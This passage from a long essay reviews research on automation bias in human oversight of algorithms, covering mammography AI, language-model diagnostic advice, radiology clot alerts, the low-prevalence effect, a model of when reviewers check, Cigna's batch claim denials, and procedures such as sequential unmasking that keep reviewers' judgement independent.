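The experiments so far mostly tested errors of commission, in which doctors accept incorrect output from the software. Adnan Taib, Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham also tested errors of omission, using a commercial product's real mistakes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the study, which appeared in July 2026. Ten mammography readers judged 60 cases unaided, then judged them again six weeks later with the AI's marks on the images. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something harmless in another 14.

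Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, readers found a median of 71 percent (about ten) unaided and 39 percent (five or six) with the AI. The same people read the same images both times, so the difficulty of the cases can't explain the drop. Any memory of the first round should have helped them in the second.

On the false alarms, the readers did better with the AI. They correctly cleared 39 percent of these cases, compared with 21 percent unaided, even though the AI had marked something in every one. The AI gave each mark a score from 0 to 100 and showed marks with scores as low as 10. On one healthy woman's mammogram, it showed marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall her when they read the images unaided, and only two did with the AI. Perhaps the readers took a score of 35 as reassurance.

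Eye-tracking cameras showed that, on the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib's explanation that readers searched less when the AI had not highlighted the right area. But a 6 percent drop in fixations is small compared with the loss of almost half of their sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. That would be a shift in criterion, like the one that labels produced in face matching. Average fixation rates can't show whether this happened, since a reader could look around the image at a normal pace and still miss the tumour's location.

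The study had only ten readers, who had little experience with AI, and the researchers deliberately chose cases full of errors. The study still suggests that missing marks can be more dangerous than false ones, because a reader can examine a false mark and reject it, but nothing on the screen draws attention to a missing one.

### Explanations that did not help

A common proposal is to have the software explain its predictions so that doctors can spot the bad ones. Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a deliberately biased model. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers recruited hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They randomly assigned 226 to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

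Each participant read nine descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused it. Two of the nine came without AI predictions (Physician's Weekly, 2023), so the researchers could measure how accurate the participants were alone. The explanations highlighted the parts of an image that had influenced the model, so a careful doctor might notice if it had relied on something irrelevant.

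*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Patient Safety Learning, 2023) reports that the standard model with explanations raised participants' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop. Because these changes are measured from the participants' own baseline, the 11.3-point drop is a better estimate of harm than the much larger gap in the mammogram experiment.

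If both effects stayed the same in practice, such a tool would improve overall accuracy as long as fewer than about 28 percent of its predictions were biased. But a biased model repeats its errors on the same kinds of patients, so they would suffer most of the harm even as average accuracy improved.

Explanations may not help, according to Sánchez, because most are approximations that a program computes after the prediction, and they may not reflect how the model reached it. Different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A persuasive explanation can therefore make a doctor trust the software more without making its errors easier to recognise.

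### Wrong advice from a language model

Language models can suggest a whole diagnosis in fluent prose. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

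Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. Physicians given the real recommendations averaged 84.9 percent and those given the flawed ones averaged 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If scores on the other three were unaffected, the share of correct first choices in the flawed cases was about 62 percent, or 29 points lower than in the control group. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

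The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so some of the 29-point difference may come from help that the second group did not get, rather than from harm done by wrong advice. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have protected these physicians somewhat from bad advice, though not fully.

Doctors can follow wrong advice even when they have read the image correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainee radiologists chose a BI-RADS category and the patient's next step. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong but the trainee chose the right category, 19.4 percent of decisions about the next step still followed the AI. The reverse, a wrong category with the right next step, happened in only 4.3 percent of readings. A hospital that checked only the categories would have missed much of the AI's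 influence.

These effects are not limited to advice from software. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice impaired physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. The volunteers in Maryland who compared faces also followed human and computer labels about equally.

*Black Box Warning* also cites a study from patient care, which looked at electrocardiograms that a machine had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians did much better than the radiologists had with planted errors, but they still accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, leaving many patients with a false diagnosis. A tenth of the cases led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

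### Alerts that doctors ignore

Clinicians also ignore software, sometimes for good reason. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. According to Sánchez, researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that about 88 percent of its alerts were false and that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases.

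Of 1,000 such alerts, about 880 would be false and 120 true. A doctor who ignored all of them would be right 88 percent of the time, but would dismiss 120 warnings about patients who had sepsis. The override rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how well doctors judge alerts. Doctors who override 88 percent may be rejecting exactly the 880 false ones, or they may be dismissing alerts at random and ignoring about 106 of the 120 true ones. To tell the difference, the hospital has to find out what happened to the patients.

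The same problem affects the largest set of field data on radiologists and AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists across 117,063 scans as an American hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious area.

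Radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the software flagged in the first year and 12 percent by the second. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it properly. The researchers say their data fit either explanation. Patient death rates hardly changed, which is reassuring, but a few extra mistakes would be hard to detect from death rates.

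Over the whole period, radiologists agreed with 84 percent of the flags. The researchers cite figures showing that, on average, software of this kind detects 88 percent of clots and correctly clears 86 percent of scans without one. With that accuracy, 84 percent of flags would be right only if about 46 percent of scans showed a clot. The hospital's software may be considerably better than average. If it isn't, and fewer than 46 percent of scans showed a clot, the radiologists must have accepted many false flags.

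Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the software flagged and others rejected almost none, even after years of using it. Unlike in the mammogram experiment, experience had no clear relationship with how often radiologists agreed with the software.

Many radiologists also paid little attention to the alerts. The most engaged group moved the cursor over 45 percent of them, a middle group over 26 percent, and the least engaged group over 8 percent. The middle group agreed with 91 percent of the flagged clots, and the other two groups each agreed with 81 percent. The researchers suggest that the least engaged radiologists were bypassing the software and the most engaged were checking it critically. However, a radiologist can notice an orange alert without moving the cursor over it, and can reach the same diagnosis from the scan alone.

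### Good predictions that radiologists underweight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested whether radiologists use accurate predictions well. In the study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. They saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Some read the same patients' X-rays in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart. The researchers judged the answers against the average opinion of five specialists.

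The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78 percent of the radiologists, yet seeing them did not improve the radiologists' average performance. The radiologists' answers did move towards the AI's predictions. Seeing the predictions improved their performance when the AI was very confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and worsened the performance of those who had been confident.

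The clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved the radiologists' performance. They therefore had something to add to the AI's output, but they did not combine the history and the output well. The five specialists had also seen the history, so it may have brought the radiologists closer to the specialists' opinion as well as to the truth.

To describe what went wrong, the researchers fitted a model that extends the odds equation used for face matches:

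odds afterwards = (LR of the AI's prediction)^b × (radiologist's own odds)^d

The exponents b and d are the weights a radiologist gives to the AI and to their own reading. Both are 1 if the radiologist combines the evidence perfectly. If b is larger than d, the radiologist overweights the AI, which the researchers call automation bias. They found the opposite, automation neglect, in which b is smaller than d.

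The harm came from radiologists treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read. They also gave the prediction too little weight, but that alone would not have made them worse, because a good prediction would still have moved their assessment in the right direction, only not far enough.

For example, a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1. The AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 3 by itself, but it rests largely on the same shadow, so it should multiply the odds by only 1.2. The right odds are 3.6 to 1, a probability of 78 percent. A radiologist who treats the prediction as new evidence gets 9 to 1, or 90 percent. One who makes the same mistake but gives the prediction only half weight (b = 0.5) gets about 5.2 to 1, or 84 percent. So a radiologist can underweight the prediction and still become too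 confident because of it.

This helps reconcile the experiment with the ones in which doctors followed bad advice. People seem to move part of the way towards the software's answer, whatever it is. They move too little when the software is more accurate than they are, and too much when it is wrong or only repeats what they have already seen. People who compared faces with the help of accurate software also made both mistakes.

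Physicians may also fail to use good advice from language models. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which half of 50 physicians had access to GPT-4 while working through difficult written cases. The median score was 76 percent for physicians with GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked poor questions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

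Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. They add that many more cases would be worth giving to a radiologist with AI if radiologists correctly combined the prediction with their own judgment. Their conclusion also depends on an academic model reading chest X-rays, and other arrangements have done better.

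### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that people and software can work well together comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening, whose final results appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening with AI.

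In the AI group, the software first gave each mammogram a risk level. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read those with low or intermediate risk, and two read those with high risk. The software also supported the radiologists as they read. About 90 percent of mammograms went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That means about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, or 45 percent fewer, close to the 44 percent reduction the researchers measured.

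| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found by screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. For the AI group it was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5 percent. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was the same in both groups, so screening with AI found more cancers without causing more false alarms.

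The benefit to patients is less certain than the rise in sensitivity suggests. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, which could be chance. The trial did show that the interval cancer rate was no more than 20 percent higher with AI, a limit set in advance. Most of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and finding them earlier may have helped, but others might never have caused harm. Needless diagnoses probably don't explain all of the rise in sensitivity, because it was in invasive cancers and not in the earliest kind, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

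It also did not measure how often radiologists caught the software's mistakes. A cancer that the software rates as low risk goes to one radiologist instead of two, and that radiologist sees no mark on it. The Nottingham results suggest that many readers would miss it. The whole system can improve even so, as an invented example with 1,000 cancers shows:

| | Found among 850 cancers that the software marks | Found among 150 cancers that the software misses | Total found |
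|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists without AI | 663 | 75 | 738 |
| Radiologists with AI | 765 | 40 | 805 |

I chose the numbers to match the trial's sensitivities.

The totals are real, but the split between the two columns is made up. In this example, the share of cancers missed by the software that radiologists catch falls from 50 to 27 percent. They still find 67 more cancers overall, because the software's marks help them with the much larger group of cancers it detects. A hospital that looked only at the total would not notice that its radiologists had become worse at catching the software's errors.

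The trial also can't show which part of the arrangement helped. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes three uses of AI in screening: replacing one radiologist as an independent reader, sorting mammograms by risk, and advising radiologists before they decide. The Swedish trial combined sorting and advice. Sorting alone can affect radiologists, because reading a batch with an unusually high share of cancers may make them more willing to recall women.

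Other screening programmes also found more cancers with AI support. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study in which one radiologist read each mammogram. AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, with no significant change in recalls. A German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. It did not randomly assign women to screening with or without AI, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

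Sánchez suggests that software helps most when doctors can easily check its advice. A radiologist can examine a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, whereas checking a language model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Colonoscopy software, which marks possible growths on the live video, fits this idea. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. However, a later study in Poland found that once endoscopists had got used to the software, they detected fewer growths without it.

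## Why reviewers check less as the machine improves

The American radiologists came to reject fewer of the blood clots that software flagged, perhaps because they learned to trust it or because they stopped checking it. Both could be true, because a reviewer gains less from checking a machine that is seldom wrong.

### When a check is worth the effort

Let p be the share of the machine's answers that are wrong, and d the chance that checking a wrong answer reveals the error. Let L be what the reviewer personally loses if an error gets through, such as a reprimand or a bad conscience, and c the cost of a check in time and effort. The reviewer gains from checking only if:

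p × d × L > c

Suppose that L is $50, c is $1 and d is 0.7. If the machine is wrong 5 percent of the time, a check saves the reviewer $1.75 on average, which is more than it costs. If the machine is wrong 1 percent of the time, a check saves only 35 cents on average, which is less than it costs. If a heavier workload raises c to $2, checking isn't worthwhile even at an error rate of 5 percent.

L excludes the harm an error does to everyone else. If a wrongful arrest does $50,000 of harm, checking the more accurate machine is worth $350 on average to the public, but still only 35 cents to the reviewer.

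Few reviewers will do this calculation, but they can learn much the same thing from experience. Someone who has checked 200 answers and found one error has learned that checking is mostly wasted effort, whether the job is comparing faces or approving an AI agent's actions.

Now let s be the share of cases that the reviewer really checks. If everything else passes automatically, the catch rate is:

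k = s × d

The table compares two machines, using made-up figures.

| | Less accurate machine | More accurate machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's error rate (p) | 5% | 1% |
| Share of cases checked (s) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance that a check finds an error (d) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Catch rate (k) | 63% | 7% |
| Errors caught per 10,000 cases | 315 | 7 |
| Errors that get through per 10,000 cases | 185 | 93 |

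With the better machine, the share of cases that end wrong falls from 1.85 to 0.93 percent, although the reviewer catches few of its errors. An organisation that tracks only final results would see an improvement and might give the reviewer some of the credit. It could discover the low catch rate by planting test cases with known errors.

The reviewer's inattention still lets more errors through. If the reviewer had gone on checking 90 percent of cases, only 37 errors per 10,000 would have been missed. Inattention also leaves the system more vulnerable if the machine gets worse. If the machine's error rate rose to 20 percent, perhaps because police began to search with poorer photographs, the inattentive reviewer would miss 1,860 errors per 10,000 and the attentive one 740. Even occasional checks would soon reveal a general decline like this, since about one check in seven would find an error.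 A decline that affected only a small group of people could go unnoticed for much longer.

The formula for k assumes that the reviewer picks cases to check at random. A reviewer who can tell which answers are doubtful will catch more errors. If the 10 percent of cases that the reviewer checks contain half of the machine's errors, the catch rate is 35 percent instead of 7. But a close lookalike with a high similarity score may seem to need checking least.

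People do not always check the cases most likely to contain errors. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI that graded students' answers. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred more selective strategies. Some of these seem sensible, such as checking borderline grades or the AI's known weaknesses, but another was to concentrate on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

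### Rare errors are easier to miss

A more accurate machine can also lower d, because people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching images for a target missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. If reviewers likewise miss a larger share of a machine's errors as those errors become rarer, the value of a check falls faster than the error rate.

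Later experiments have repeated the result many times. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of targets when targets appear in a tenth of images or fewer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for trained radiologists and airport security officers.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted stronger evidence before reporting one. Their criterion shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The analysis found no significant difference between novices and professionals.

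As with accurate face-matching software, such a shift keeps mistakes rare but is a bad policy when a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8 standard deviations. Small studies had the most extreme results, which can happen when journals favour striking findings. More than half of the eligible comparisons also lacked the data the researchers needed.

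The shift was also larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues cite a face-matching experiment in which rare mismatches caused the shift only when people got this feedback. Being told repeatedly that they were right to find nothing presumably teaches people to expect nothing. Most reviewers at work get much less feedback, so laboratory experiments may exaggerate the problem.

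This complicates the case for giving reviewers more feedback. A passport officer may learn from feedback which differences between faces matter, but may also learn that impostors are rare.

Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and making people respond more slowly. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets. It gave people feedback during bursts of searches in which targets were frequent, but it also caused more false alarms.

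### Attention during monitoring

People may also miss rare errors because they have stopped paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials, and tracked when their minds wandered. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to these lapses.

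Such lapses can look like a shifted criterion in the data, because someone whose mind has wandered will probably give the answer that is usually right.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on people who monitor automated systems. People monitored less well when other tasks competed for their attention. This affected experts as well as beginners, and practice alone did not solve the problem. The finding fits the inequality, because each check takes time and attention that a busy reviewer needs for other work. A procedure that gives a radiologist or a detective one more thing to check may therefore weaken the checks they already make.

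### Skill without practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating most of a job leaves people with the parts the machine cannot do and takes away the practice that would keep them good at the job. She concluded that they need more training than before.

The Polish colonoscopy study is the most direct evidence of such a loss among doctors, and Sánchez found no other study that measured it directly. In the three months before four centres introduced AI, 19 experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4 percent. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, or 22.4 percent. The drop was six points, but could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5.

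Sánchez warns that the study did not assign colonoscopies at random, so a change in the patients, the season or some longer trend could explain the drop. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have kept it but become used to waiting for the software to mark a growth. That would be a problem of attention, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

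However, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that learning with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, though they assessed only six endoscopists. Perhaps the software helps beginners learn what to look for but makes experienced doctors look less actively. Evidence on whether AI improves or erodes endoscopists' skill is scarce, according to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*.

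An organisation could easily overlook a loss of skill. In the example with the more accurate machine, if d fell by about a fifth, from 0.7 to 0.55 (roughly the relative drop in the Polish study), the errors that get through would rise only from 93 to about 95 per 10,000, because the reviewer was already catching so few. The loss would matter much more if the software failed and the reviewer had to work alone.

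### Effort, stakes and attitude

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether extra effort discourages people from correcting a machine. In the experiment, 2,784 online participants checked ten greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The screen attributed the figures to an AI, but the researchers had chosen them. The researchers scored participants on the last seven figures, four of which were wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment.

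Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type in the right one. Those with the extra work rejected fewer figures and missed more errors, as the inequality predicts when c rises. But they also rejected fewer correct figures and were slightly more accurate overall, at 68 percent compared with 66. The difference in accuracy disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. Having to supply an answer may discourage people from rejecting a figure on a hunch as well as from correcting a real mistake.

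The inequality also predicts that people will check less after the machine has made a good start, but participants did about equally well whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. Three figures may be too few to build trust, though, and any trust would not have lasted long with four errors in the next seven.

A bonus made no difference either. The researchers offered half of the participants £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10 percent. That is worth 7.5 pence to the average participant, so the study hardly tested the effect of a serious personal stake. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards did help people find rare targets, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward.

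Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have been doing their best. Participants caught 82 percent of the errors that were simple slips, such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of those that required understanding the reporting rules. A bigger bonus can't do much to help a reviewer who doesn't recognise the error.

About 1,230 participants had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who viewed AI favourably missed more errors and were less accurate than the sceptics. An earlier face-matching experiment found no such relationship, but it had only 56 participants. People's attitudes were not assigned at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their advantage. Scepticism also helped because most of the scored suggestions were wrong. The sceptics rejected more correct figures too, which would be a serious drawback with a machine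 that is right 99 percent of the time.

Low stakes may explain much of the automation bias researchers have measured. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. All four studies that found no bias gave experts tasks like those in their own jobs.

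Professionals may therefore check more carefully than the experiments suggest. Still, experts in a study may be more careful than usual because they know researchers are watching them, and the clinicians who accepted a quarter of the false heart readings did so while treating real patients. A job can also give professionals reasons not to check.

### Cigna's claim denials

In March 2023, ProPublica reported that the health insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX to compare each claim's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. If they didn't match, the system sent the claim to a company doctor, who could sign denials in batches. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

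That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. Five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for both months.

The doctors had little reason to spend longer on each case. Cigna sent them monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared, so a slow check could count against them. The company expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal, so doctors would hear about few of their errors. Former employees said the doctors did not see patients' records. If so, even a long check might not have revealed a mistake.

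One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, was a physician, and the test had shown a deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test had been necessary.

Checking carefully could put a doctor's job at risk. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, said her bosses told her in 2020 to work faster or risk being fired. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’ Cases* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that she had been catching wrong names, body parts and diseases in files that Cigna's nurses had reviewed. The first reviewers in her account were people, but a doctor who checks software under the same pressure has the same reason to hurry.

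According to ProPublica, Cigna designed the process to make denials cheap, so the case does not show reviewers checking less because a machine had proved accurate. Under the usual procedure, a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying many small claims without review had been cheaper. It is also not known how many of the denials were wrong. The number of appeals is a poor guide, since many people will pay a small bill rather than go to the trouble of appealing.

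Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine tests and cannot deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a later statement in which the company said the process is "not powered by AI or an algorithm" and that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial.

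Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial. A doctor may need very little time if the only question is whether a code is on a list. But van Terheyden's claim depended on whether he had needed the test, which the outside reviewer decided by reading his medical record.

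In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the patients' lawsuit against Cigna proceed. Their insurance plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that it met this requirement because its doctors operate the system. Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

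Drozd also dismissed the claim that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He removed three of the six plaintiffs after Cigna provided evidence that PXDX had not handled their claims. At this stage, he was deciding only whether the patients had a plausible case, not whether their account was true.

Two of the original plaintiffs remained by late August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They had not yet asked the court to let them represent other patients. The California trial was scheduled for November 2027, so the court had not decided how closely Cigna's doctors looked at the claims they denied. A similar lawsuit was under way in Connecticut.

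## Procedures that keep the reviewer's judgement independent

Reviewers lean towards an answer they have already seen, whether it came from a machine or a colleague, and they seldom find out when they were wrong. Organisations can change what reviewers see before they decide, or measure how many errors reviewers miss. Researchers have tested some of these remedies on professionals, but others only on volunteers or not at all.

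| Remedy | Failure it addresses | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the machine's answer | The answer sways the reviewer | Tested on volunteers; some fingerprint laboratories use a version of it |
| Hiding scores and shuffling lists | Reviewers favour candidates at the top | Proposed |
| Blind verification | The second reviewer follows the first | In use in fingerprint laboratories; little evidence on how many errors it prevents |
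| Adding known-innocent people to the list | Nobody notices a wrong choice | Tested on fingerprint examiners and students |
| Planting test cases | Nobody knows the catch rate | In use in baggage screening; proposed for face searches |
| Combining separate judgements | Reviewers give the machine the wrong weight | Tested on face examiners and students |

### Warnings and extra information

The simplest remedy is to warn reviewers that the machine can be wrong, but this seems to do little. Fysh and Bindemann found that students warned about wrong labels followed the labels more than students told to ignore the labels. In *Biased and Biasing*, Dror (2025) argues that people can't remove a bias by willpower, because much of it works without their awareness, and that trying to suppress it can make it stronger. The article reviews research on the justice system and does not test warnings about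 face matches.

An explanation gives the reviewer something to check, but explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model's advice. Checking every explanation takes effort, so people may instead treat the presence of one as a sign that the machine is competent, as Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggest in *To Trust or to Think*.

In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje and colleagues tested other ways of presenting the machine's answer. They ran three preregistered face-matching experiments using real answers from an open-source program that was right on about 93 percent of the pairs.

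In the first experiment, 94 participants were told that the program was 95 percent accurate, that it was 70 percent accurate, or nothing about its accuracy. What they were told made no significant difference to how well they did. In the second, with 78 people, the share of pairs showing different people was 50, 10 or 5 percent. Accuracy did not change significantly, although people were more inclined to answer "match" when mismatches were rare. This was a weak test because the 10 and 5 percent conditions contained only four and two mismatched pairs, respectively.

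In the third experiment, 75 people saw either the program's answer alone or the answer with a similarity score. The score raised accuracy by 1.13 percentage points and made people more certain, but it did not help them when the program was wrong.

People in this experiment were 29 percentage points less accurate on pairs that the program got wrong than on pairs it got right. Some of that gap may exist because the program's real mistakes are likely to be on pairs that are hard for people too. On average, people using the program did worse than the program alone, but 33 of the 75 beat it when they saw the scores.

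### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

If people are still swayed by the machine's answer after a warning, designers can delay the answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested this with "cognitive forcing", which interrupts quick decisions to make people think. They showed 199 online volunteers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of the questions.

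Some volunteers saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient, in percent.

| Questions | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| AI was wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |

Forcing reduced the share of people who followed a wrong suggestion from 64 to 48 percent. People subject to forcing still did much worse on those questions than people without the AI, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. They also rejected more good advice. When the AI was right, the averages imply that accuracy was about 67 percent with forcing, compared with about 72 percent with explanations.

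If the AI were wrong only 1 percent of the time and the effects stayed the same, forcing would lower overall accuracy by nearly five percentage points. It might still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one, as when a match could lead to an arrest.

The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than waiting. People found the forcing designs more complex. They also rated them slightly lower for liking and trust, but not significantly so. Across all the designs with an AI, people who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An organisation that lets its staff choose the software they like best may therefore end up with software that lets more errors through.

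In early face-matching studies, researchers also tried showing people the machine's answer only after they had decided or when they asked for it. Kokje and colleagues report that this did not significantly change overall accuracy, though it changed how people relied on the machine. Since people may still change their first answer after seeing the machine's, the procedure also has to control those changes.

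Forensic scientists have a stricter version of the procedure the FBI adopted after the Mayfield error, called linear sequential unmasking. Both begin with an analysis of the crime-scene evidence alone. According to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, linear sequential unmasking also limits how examiners may change that analysis later and requires them to document any changes. An expanded version also sets the order in which experts consider the other information. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, they start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant.

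*Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes how the Dutch police have built this sequence into their fingerprint software. An examiner marks each detail in the crime-scene print in green, yellow or red, depending on how confident they are in it. The software shows the print on file only after the examiner has locked this analysis. The examiner must use blue for any detail they notice later with the help of the print on file.

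Under this system, an examiner who followed the rules would have marked the five non-existent points in the Mayfield identification in blue. A colleague could then have seen how much of the agreement depended on Mayfield's own print. However, Riemen manages the Dutch system, and the article gives no error rates from before and after the change.

Sequential unmasking suits some tasks better than others. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a review, finds it unclear how investigators could apply the expanded version when examining a scene. In a face search, a reviewer can describe the probe image before seeing any candidates, but will still know that the software chose every face on the list for its resemblance to the probe.

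### Hiding scores and shuffling the list

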